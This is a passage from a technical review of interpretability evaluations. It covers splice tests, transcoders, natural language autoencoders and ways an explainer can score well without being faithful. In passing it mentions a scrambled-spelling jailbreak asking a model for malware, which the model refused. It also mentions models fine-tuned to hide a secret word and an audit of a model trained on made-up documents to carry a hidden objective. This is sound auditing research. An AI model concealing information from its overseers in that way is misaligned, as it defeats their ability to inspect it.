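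JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. W(j) holds the encoder weights at layer j, D(j→k) holds the decoder weights from layer j to layer k, and ŷ(k) is the reconstructed MLP output at layer k.

The two replacement models differ in what they take from the original model. An *attention pattern* is the set of weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. A *normalisation denominator* is the number the model divides a vector by to bring it to a standard size before processing it.

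| Part of the model | Full version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Reconstructions | Reconstructions plus error terms |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Copied from the original run |
| Normalisation denominators | Computed afresh | Copied from the original run |
| What attention heads move between positions | Original weights | Original weights |
| Prompts it works on | Any | The one in the original run |

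#### The full version

The full version tests splicing with all the MLPs replaced at once, so errors build up as they do when SAEs are spliced in at several layers. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error, averaged over the layers, was about 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced, the most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

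Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens could not raise the score. But all the original attention layers stayed in place, and attention can produce some answers largely by itself. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, attention heads can copy "Sally" from the earlier mention. To find out how many matches arose this way, researchers could replace every MLP's output with its average on the same prompts and report that match rate beside the 50%.

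No newer figure has replaced this one for this model, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still cites it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher match of 98.7% for Qwen3-0.6B with transcoders, on prompts from its own memory tasks. The two numbers are comparable only if both replacement models ran without error terms, because any transcoder would reach 100% with them.

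#### Why the local version is exact

For each layer and position, the local version stores the error e = y − ŷ, where y is the original MLP output on this prompt and ŷ is the reconstruction, and then adds e back to ŷ. This makes its output identical to the original model's, which can be shown layer by layer. Both models start from the same token embeddings. If their residual streams are equal on entering a layer, attention has the same inputs and patterns in both, so it adds the same vector. The MLP step then adds ŷ + e in the local version and y in the original, and these are equal. The residual streams therefore stay equal through every layer, and the outputs match.

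As with a single splice, adding the error terms back makes the output match the original model's exactly, however bad the explainer is. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds a local replacement model for an image generator, reports the same match up to floating-point error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

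In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. The local version reproduced the refusal but explained almost nothing about it, because almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term. The researchers therefore could not trace where the refusal came from.

The error terms alone make the output exact, since attention would compute the same patterns from the same inputs. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the patterns and denominators to make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. They can then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each feature, token embedding and error term contributes to later features and to the output.

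But frozen attention patterns can also contain the answer. In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step took place in the attention patterns. If someone removed the error terms but kept the patterns frozen, the spliced model might still choose B even if the transcoder had lost everything about the war. A test of the model's output should therefore let the model recompute its attention patterns.

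#### Scoring the local version

Because the local version always reproduces the original model's output, researchers score it by how much of its attribution graph runs through error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two usual measures. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that travels only along paths free of error terms.

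The replacement score is lower than completeness because it excludes every path that contains an error term. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Path length may explain most of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%, and if each keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. These results are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

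More recent scores are in a similar range. *Cross-Layer TopK* reaches a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence depends on error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

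A better replacement score doesn't necessarily mean that the model with all transcoders in place and no error terms matches the original more closely. In a follow-up by five organisations (introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to reduce the KL divergence in that setup. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

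The same group tested *skip transcoders*, which add a linear function of the layer's input to the output of the sparse features. The linear function is another path around the explanation, since it carries information that never appears among the features. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better. The researchers suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the linear path carries can improve reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

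Shabalin and Piotrowski found a wider gap between the two kinds of measure. Their alternative to transcoders keeps only the most active of each MLP's own neurons and applies a trained linear map to them. When all the MLPs were replaced, it had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a much higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, the lower KL divergence may partly reflect the linear map's training, which included the same measure.

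#### What happens when something changes

Researchers can test the local version only by changing something and comparing how the two models respond. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and measured the change in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They matched much less closely over further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation denominators adjust to a perturbation in the original model but stay fixed in the local version. They froze the original model's attention patterns for this test, so it leaves out any effect the perturbation would have had through attention.

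Frozen attention makes some of the attribution graph's predictions almost certain to hold. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, its effect on B depends on fixed weights and attention patterns that both models share, so suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the indirect effects as the real test, such as whether reducing B then changes feature C and the output.

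## Explainers that copy the model's weights or are trained together with it

An explainer that starts as a copy of the model may be able to repeat the model's computation, so its explanation doesn't need to contain the result. If researchers train an explainer to keep the model's output unchanged, a small change in output in a splice test mostly confirms that the training worked. Copied weights are mainly a problem for NLAs, while training on what the test measures is mainly a problem for some recent ways of training SAEs.

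### The design of a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. They take the activation h at a layer l, usually about two thirds of the way through.

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation vector, h, and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally looks up a fixed vector for each token, but the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.

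The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops after layer l. It receives the explanation inside a fixed prompt that asks for a summary of it. The activation at the last token of this prompt then goes through an affine map, meaning a multiplication by a matrix A plus a constant vector c. If F stands for the first l layers of the original model, the two vectors are

h = F(passage)

ĥ = A · F′(explanation) + c

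where F′ starts as a copy of F. Training changes F′, A and c.

Two fresh copies don't work together, because the verbalizer has never received a layer l activation where it expects a token, and it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

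The two copies then train together. The verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to match the original vectors more closely. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer by rewarding explanations that lead to a small reconstruction error, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

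This training compares vectors and never runs the model's later layers, so a splice test of an NLA measures something the NLA was not directly trained for. That is a point in the test's favour, but the copied weights are a separate problem.

### What the reconstructor can work out for itself

Suppose the verbalizer responds to the Dallas prompt by repeating it, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the original model, the early layers looked up that Dallas is in Texas. The reconstructor began with the same layers, so it can look up the same fact from the quoted words. Its vector then contains the Texas component, the later layers produce "Austin", and the loss increase is close to zero. But the explanation is only a copy of the prompt, which the reader already had.

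An SAE's decoder can't do this, because it only adds up directions. If its reconstruction contains Texas, that information came from the coefficients in the explanation.

A reconstructor that starts with copied weights still has to learn to carry the result from the last quoted word to the end of its own prompt, where it produces its vector. That is presumably much easier than learning geography from nothing.

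The text doesn't have to be an exact quotation either. "A question about the capital of the state that Dallas is in" would allow the same lookup. A good splice score for this explanation shows that the text identifies the input well enough for a language model to redo the computation, but not that the text describes what the original model had computed by layer l.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the verbalizer reproduces its input word for word, "input inversion". They argue that complete inversion is impossible because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer contexts. They find that some explanations quote whole sentences, but say that quoting does not dominate. They suggest that, with so few tokens, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does. They also acknowledge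 that the problem could emerge with stronger training.

The length limit works better against copying in long transcripts than in a typical splice test. Many splice tests use 128-token passages, which would fit into a 500-token explanation several times over. In a long context, the limit does stop a verbalizer from copying everything, but the activation may depend mostly on the last few dozen tokens, and copying those could be enough for a good score.

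They also translated the explanations into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Since few exact quotations should survive translation, this suggests that the reconstructions don't rely much on literal quotation. It doesn't rule out the looser kind of inversion, because a French description of the Dallas prompt still mentions Dallas.

The warm start gives a rough idea of how much variance a description of the input can explain. Claude wrote its summaries from the text alone, and imitating them was enough to reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure. The rest of the improvement could come from explanations that report what the model has inferred or that describe the text in more useful detail. Neither the FVE nor a splice score can be used to tell which of these happened.

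### The text-inversion objection

People who raise this concern about NLAs often call it "text inversion", a term from work on *activation oracles*, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that many of the oracles' apparent successes could be explained by the oracle recovering the text near the activation and paraphrasing it. Oracles could do this because most of their training consisted of predicting nearby words. A correct answer was therefore not evidence that the oracle had extracted any deeper information from the activation.

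A longer write-up, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which inversion can't help because the text is the same in both conditions. The researchers gave a model maths problems with or without a necessary piece of information, then found 54 stretches of neutral text, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted naturally into its reasoning in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer in both cases for 53 of the 54. It did better in other tests. For example, when the researchers shifted the model's activations towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected this before the change was visible in the text.

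An activation oracle can't undergo a splice test because it has no reconstructor. Text inversion makes both an oracle's correct answers and an NLA's good reconstructions less informative. The oracle results are therefore a reason to check NLAs for the same problem, but they don't show that NLAs have it.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied two earlier ways of turning activations into text. One of them, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. On six sets of factual questions, LIT answered 64% correctly for the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, without any activations. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the text-only version scored 68% and LIT scored 61%.

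To test inversion directly, they then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six sets, was again about 64%. So the activations contained enough of the input to account for LIT's whole score, although this doesn't prove that LIT worked by recovering the text.

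#### Knowledge in the verbalizer's weights

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can also add facts that neither the input nor the activation contains. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer, LIT, on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave it activations from a model that had never learned these facts. LIT should have scored zero if it reported only what was in the activations, but it scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities, but LIT could only have learned that list in training.

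In the opposite case, only the model had learned the invented facts, and the verbalizer scored zero. The score therefore followed what the verbalizer had learned more closely than what the model had learned.

When an NLA starts as a copy of the model under study, it is difficult to rule out that its explanations draw on its own weights rather than on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from made-up documents, about an Oxford study of biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They built the NLA from this same version. Some of its explanations named the study, even though the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. The activation may have contained the study's name, but the verbalizer's weights had absorbed the same documents and could have supplied it. NLAs at a later layer didn't produce references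 to the scoring systems, although they presumably started with the same knowledge, which favours the activation as the source.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, September 2026) separates these possibilities much better. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, training every copy to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. They then read the copies' activations with the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the original models. These verbalizers contained no information about which word a copy was hiding.

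In one comparison, the three copies of a model received exactly the same text, which contained none of the three words. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must have come from the activations, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, which rules out text inversion and the verbalizer's own knowledge.

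This is good evidence that NLA explanations can contain information that isn't in the input, but it doesn't measure how much a reconstruction depends on that information. An NLA's explanation might name the secret word even if most of its splice score comes from describing the prompt.

### Copied neurons and skip connections

Sparse explainers don't start as copies of a language model, but they can end up with parts that closely match the model's. An ordinary MLP is a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constants,

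MLP(x) = v₁·σ(u₁·x) + v₂·σ(u₂·x) + … + vₙ·σ(uₙ·x)

where u determines when a neuron is active, v is what the neuron adds to the output, and σ is a function such as ReLU. A transcoder has the same form with more terms. If σ is ReLU and the transcoder has at least n features, it can copy every u and every v and reproduce the MLP exactly. This is the transcoder's version of the identity map. The sparsity penalty discourages a complete copy, because too many neurons may be active at once, but it doesn't stop a transcoder from copying the most useful neurons.

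Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this happens often. They call a transcoder feature that reproduces one of the MLP's neurons a *neuron feature*. These were common among the features active on typical text and in attribution graphs, and also appeared in examples that earlier papers had studied. They saw similar patterns in cross-layer transcoders and in SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also got features about as easy to interpret as a transcoder's by processing the original neurons' activations. They report some clear transcoder features with no matching neuron, such as features for colours or for particular pairs of words, but are unsure whether the original model represents these.

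An explainer can be right to copy a neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A good explainer of that model should find those neurons. An SAE's error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the transcoder's features matched the true vectors much more closely.

A transcoder that copies neurons therefore scores well legitimately, because it computes part of the result in the same way as the MLP. An NLA that quotes its input, by contrast, leaves the computation out of its explanation. However, copying neurons may not make anything easier to understand. People started using sparse dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a copy of such a neuron is just as confusing as the original. Researchers can check for this by counting how many of the active features match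 a neuron, and by comparing the transcoder's splice score with the score from keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons.

Skip transcoders, with their extra linear path, raise a related question. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives their formula:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

TopK keeps only the largest feature values, but the skip term, W_skip · x, uses every number in the input on every token. In Pythia-160M, where the input and output each have 768 numbers, W_skip contains 589,824 weights. These are learned during training rather than copied from the MLP, but the skip term can still reproduce whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is close to linear.

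The argument for the skip connection is that it improves the approximation of the MLP without lowering interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adds that transcoders sometimes reconstruct less well than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this. The skip connection may also free the sparse features to represent the parts of the computation that a linear map can't handle. But the interpretability scores cover only the sparse features, not the part of the output that comes through W_skip. Both *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* and *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which uses the same design, leave a closer analysis of the skip connection to future work.

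The natural baseline for a splice test is the same transcoder with all its features set to zero, which leaves only W_skip · x + b₂. If, in an invented example, this baseline recovers 70% of the loss and the full transcoder recovers 85%, the features that people read account for only 15 of the 85 percentage points. A stricter baseline would be the best linear map fitted on its own, since W_skip was trained only in combination with the features.

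### Training on the splice test

The splice test is a useful check on an ordinary SAE partly because the SAE trains on a different objective. *End-to-end* SAEs lose this advantage because they train on the KL divergence at the output, as described earlier. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced them in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their loss keeps the usual sparsity penalty but does not directly reward reproducing the activation.

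The researchers chose this objective because an ordinary SAE may use its limited number of features on patterns that vary a lot but barely affect the model. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, one direction in the activations varied a great deal, and the ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 features that mostly pointed away from it. Yet replacing the activation's component in that direction with a value from other text, leaving out the first token, gave a KL divergence of only 0.01. The SAE trained on the new objective had 2 features in the same cluster.

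An end-to-end SAE's reconstruction might produce the right output by triggering computations in the later layers that the original activation never triggers. To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues trained another version with an extra loss term that also keeps the activations in all the later layers close to their original values. The next table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that have similar loss increases.

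| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Loss increase (nats) | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needs less than half as many active features as the ordinary one. Put another way, with the same number of active features, both new versions have less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's loss increase. But the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions are less than a third as long as the real activations. The model gets away with this because it rescales the vector before each layer reads it. (The lengths in the table leave out the first token.)

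The end-to-end SAE also differs from the original in ways that rescaling doesn't explain. It left the activations in later layers much further from their original values than the ordinary SAE did, which suggests the spliced model reached similar outputs through different computations. Two end-to-end SAEs that started from different random values also learned quite different features.

The extra term fixes much of this. With it, later activations were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and different random starts gave similar features. In automated ratings, these features were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. However, training takes two to three and a half times as long.

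Braun and colleagues anticipate an objection based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They answer that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, since a lower loss increase is a better result if the goal is behavioural faithfulness. But the splice test still isn't independent evidence of descriptive or mechanistic faithfulness. For an end-to-end SAE, that evidence has to come from measures outside its training, such as the similarity of features between random starts. Even the closeness of later activations stops being independent evidence once it is part of the training objective.

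### Changing the model to suit its explainer

Chen, Engels and Tegmark keep the SAE fixed and adjust the model instead. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they splice a finished SAE into a model and train small additions to the model's weights. For a weight matrix W, the usual output Wx becomes

Wx + ABx

where A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. This is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models with little compute. W itself stays frozen. Training adjusts A and B to bring the output of the adapted model, with the SAE in place, closer to the output of the original model without it.

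The researchers trained on 15 million tokens and tested on a separate million. The method removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase across a range of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models. The benefit was larger when they spliced in several SAEs at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the total loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. On Gemma-2-2B, the method also reached the same loss as end-to-end training 3 to 20 times faster, but the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

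After LoRA fine-tuning, the spliced model differs from the original in its weights as well as in the activation. A small loss increase then shows that the adapted model and the SAE together behave like the original, but not that the original's later layers could function on the SAE's reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they change the model and that "for some applications, this might not be acceptable". But the adaptation brings the spliced model's output closer to the original's, so someone who intends to use the SAE anyway gets a combination that is more faithful to the original model. They also found that the activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to their original values, unlike with end-to-end SAEs. The adapted models still worked well without the SAE. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 49.3% to 50.0% and Gemma-2-9B's fell from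 70.0% to 68.8%.

Their results may also help explain ordinary splice tests. In the main Gemma experiments, the researchers adapted only the layers after the SAE. Those layers received the reconstruction in place of the whole residual stream, so adapting them couldn't recover information the SAE had lost. It could only help them make better use of what remained. The improvement therefore suggests that a good part of the usual loss increase occurs because the reconstructions take a form that the later layers weren't trained on, rather than because information is missing. Adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all of them, which is consistent with the correction being fairly simple.

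The improvement may also have come from the adapted layers learning new ways to predict the text, which would lower the loss without making better use of the explanation. One control would be to train the same adaptation around an explainer that always returns the average activation. Any improvement there could not come from the content of an explanation.

How much the change of model matters depends on the researchers' goal. If they want to explain a model that people already use, results from the adapted model are only indirect evidence. If they are willing to deploy the adapted model with the SAE permanently in place, the problem mostly goes away, because the SAE's features are then part of the system people use. They would still need to decide whether the loss in performance is acceptable.

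### Controls

For an NLA, the most informative control is probably a raw-text baseline. Researchers would replace each explanation with the same number of tokens from the end of the input, and train a separate reconstructor to rebuild the activation from them. A reconstructor trained only on explanations might do badly on raw text just because it had never seen any. They would then splice in both reconstructions. If the raw text scores as well as the explanation, the splice score isn't evidence that the explanation contains anything beyond the input. If the explanation does clearly better, it has at least compressed the input usefully, and it may also include something the model inferred.

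The raw-text baseline is more informative on long passages than on short ones. When the whole passage fits into the token budget, the text contains everything that determines the activation, so a strong enough reconstructor could score almost perfectly, and even an excellent explanation could score lower than the baseline.

Another control is to build the reconstructor from a different model, which can't rerun the original's layers. This removes the copied weights but not the shared knowledge, since almost any capable language model has learned that Dallas is in Texas. A small model with little factual knowledge would be a stricter control. If its reconstruction contains Texas, the explanation is more likely to have included it.

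A low score with a different model is harder to interpret. The new reconstructor has to learn the original model's activation space from scratch, and may fail even when the explanation is good. Li and colleagues had this problem with the verbalizer. When they used Ministral instead of Llama to read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell from 41–84% to 0–20%. To estimate how much of a drop comes from the change of model, researchers could first give the new reconstructor the full input text. Its score on that text is a rough ceiling for its score with an explanation.

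Jakkli and colleagues recommend running activation oracles without any activation, to see what they produce from their own weights. The same check works for an NLA's verbalizer. When the average activation replaces the real one, the explanations should become generic and the splice score should fall to about the level of mean ablation. Any specific facts that remain must come from the verbalizer.

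Explainers trained on the splice objective need held-out scores, but held-out text alone is not enough. Testing on new passages, as Chen and colleagues did, rules out memorisation of particular passages. It doesn't show whether the explainer has learned to exploit the later layers, because those layers are the same for every passage. One way to test for that is to splice the SAE into a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model whose later layers are slightly different. If an end-to-end SAE loses much more of its score than an ordinary SAE does, its training probably relied on details of the original layers. For an adapted model, researchers should also report the loss with the SAE in the unadapted model, because only that figure comes from an ordinary splice test.

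## When the explanation is text: good reconstruction with false statements

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a paragraph that is mostly false, because training can teach it to infer the right vector from false text as well as from true text. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much this happens in NLAs. Their results all show that a high reconstruction score doesn't mean the statements are true, but differ on how much the false statements contribute to the score.

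### Splicing in written feature descriptions

An earlier project by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested written explanations in a setting where false ones should do badly. It used a version of the stricter test that Bricken and colleagues had proposed. EleutherAI replaced an SAE's encoder with a language model, which had to predict a feature's activity from a written description of the feature and a passage of text. The SAE's decoder could then turn the predictions into an activation for the model under study, Gemma-2-9B.

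In preliminary runs, replacing the whole encoder this way almost completely destroyed the model's performance. To find out why, the researchers measured three parts of the task separately. They used an SAE at layer 11 with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a typical token.

- Recognising active features: Llama-3.1-8B recognised 42% of them from their descriptions. The 70-billion-parameter version managed 44%.
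- Ruling out inactive features: the smaller model got about 90% of these right. But 10% of 131,000 is about 13,000 features wrongly switched on, against 50 that should be on. The researchers estimate that the model would need to get at least 99.9% right.
- Estimating how strongly a feature is active: the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values.

They also tried splicing under much easier conditions, where the language model only had to recognise which features were active and the SAE supplied their true values. Even then, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats when the language model missed some of the most active features.

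A good result would have been strong evidence for the descriptions. Llama wasn't trained alongside the model that wrote them, so it had to take the words in their ordinary sense, and the reconstruction could be accurate only if the descriptions were mostly right about when each feature is active. The bad result is harder to interpret, because the descriptions may have been false or too vague, or Llama may have applied good descriptions badly.

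An NLA's reconstructor, by contrast, trains on whatever its verbalizer writes. This is probably a large part of why NLAs reconstruct activations so much better, but it also means the text no longer has to be true when read in the ordinary way.

### What NLA studies measure

Studies of NLAs mostly report reconstruction quality and leave out the splice test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVE. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between activations and their reconstructions (*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*). Neither study gives a spliced loss, so we can't compare it with reconstruction quality on the same NLA. Splicing in Chalnev's reconstructions could well do large damage to the model's predictions, since a cosine of 0.8 means that 36% of the reconstruction's squared length is perpendicular to the original activation.

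Most of the evidence about false statements therefore concerns distances between vectors. Some of it applies directly to the splice test, because the spliced model receives only the reconstruction. If a true explanation and a false one produce the same vector, they get the same splice score.

If the two vectors differ slightly, the splice test may be stricter than the FVE. Changing "Texas" to "California" in an explanation might lower the FVE by a tiny amount and still change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A splice test on prompts whose answers depend on the false detail could therefore catch some errors that barely affect the FVE, and it would be useful to know how many.

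### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that text can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation without describing what the activation does. They imagine a two-part explanation: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

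They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness who remembers a suspect's shirt can help the police pick out the right person without knowing what that person did.

The argument establishes that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true statements, but not how often the statements are false when reconstruction is good. A true statement about an activation's role might well help to identify the activation. The word "sorry" appears in apologies, in rejections and in the name of a board game, and a model about to soften bad news is presumably in a different state from one listing board games. A verbalizer that correctly reported the difference would then earn a better score. How strongly the score favors true statements in practice is an empirical question.

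Chalnev found that text descriptions can identify activations very well and still contain false details. He generated descriptions of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, turned each one back into a vector and looked for the nearest original activation, which was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions gave the correct answer, and only about half contained its first digit. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, got the first digit right every time, so the activations held information about the answer that the descriptions left out or replaced with a wrong number.

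Chalnev's explanation is that training rewards the decoder for writing "something that makes the model land in a similar state", not for stating what the activation means.

Denamganaï tested the distinction on the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of the conversation. Each account then went into two kinds of lineup with eight alternatives:

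- In the identification lineups, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.
- In the truth lineups, the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed to something false.

Various automatic judges then tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's explanation. The score is the improvement over a judge given an explanation of the wrong conversation, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. A score of 0% means the explanation didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

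For Qwen, the judges gained 58 to 74% on the identification lineups. On the truth lineups, a language model reading the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the same judge reading the conversation gained 92 to 100%. The explanations were good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but of little use for checking a specific claim about that conversation.

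Some of that shortfall could arise because a single activation doesn't hold every detail of a conversation. In another experiment, however, Denamganaï looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can be checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, so the omission came from the verbalizer.

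### Starting an NLA from false statements

Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which two researchers trained an NLA to be wrong from the beginning. For the warm start, they asked Claude to work out the relevant features of each text as usual, but then to write related nonsense. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from these false summaries and another from ordinary ones, with the same settings.

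Claude Opus 4.8 then split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each one against its text. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows the full truth about the activation.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before joint training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
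| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false claims ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the other NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Joint training improved the other NLA's reconstructions too, but made its claims less truthful.

One likely reason is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction quality. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Explanations in this format end with a paragraph about the final token, and another NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The quoted word is correct, but a reader learns very little from it about what the model is thinking.

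The false statements may also carry information. If a verbalizer consistently mentions medieval pottery when the text is about textiles, the reconstructor can learn that "medieval pottery" means textiles.

A companion experiment supports the idea that training keeps whatever helps reconstruction. The researchers added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every one of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of joint training. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping to tell them apart. A false statement can remain after training if it varies with the activation, because it then helps reconstruction.

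These results come from one fairly small model and a fifth of the training documents that the standard recipe uses, and even the ordinary NLA made plausible claims less than 8% of the time. For the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was lower, at about 0.61. The two NLAs explain different models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but better reconstruction clearly wasn't the reason the Opus 4.6 NLA made more plausible claims.

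A claim that is false about the text can also be true of the activation. For example, when an explanation names a king whom the text never mentions, the activation may have represented him. This might excuse some of the errors about related names, but it seems very unlikely to excuse 99% of an NLA's claims.

### Changing the explanation and measuring the effect

Researchers can also start with a finished NLA, change the text of an explanation, and see how much the reconstruction suffers.

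#### Rewording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and shuffled their bullet points, and the FVE fell only slightly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tested a wider range of changes using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's score is a cosine similarity rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match. The original explanations scored 0.84.

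| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

These results are good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the words' meaning rather than on a hidden pattern in spelling or punctuation. They don't show whether the explanation is true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is also false.

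#### Deleting claims

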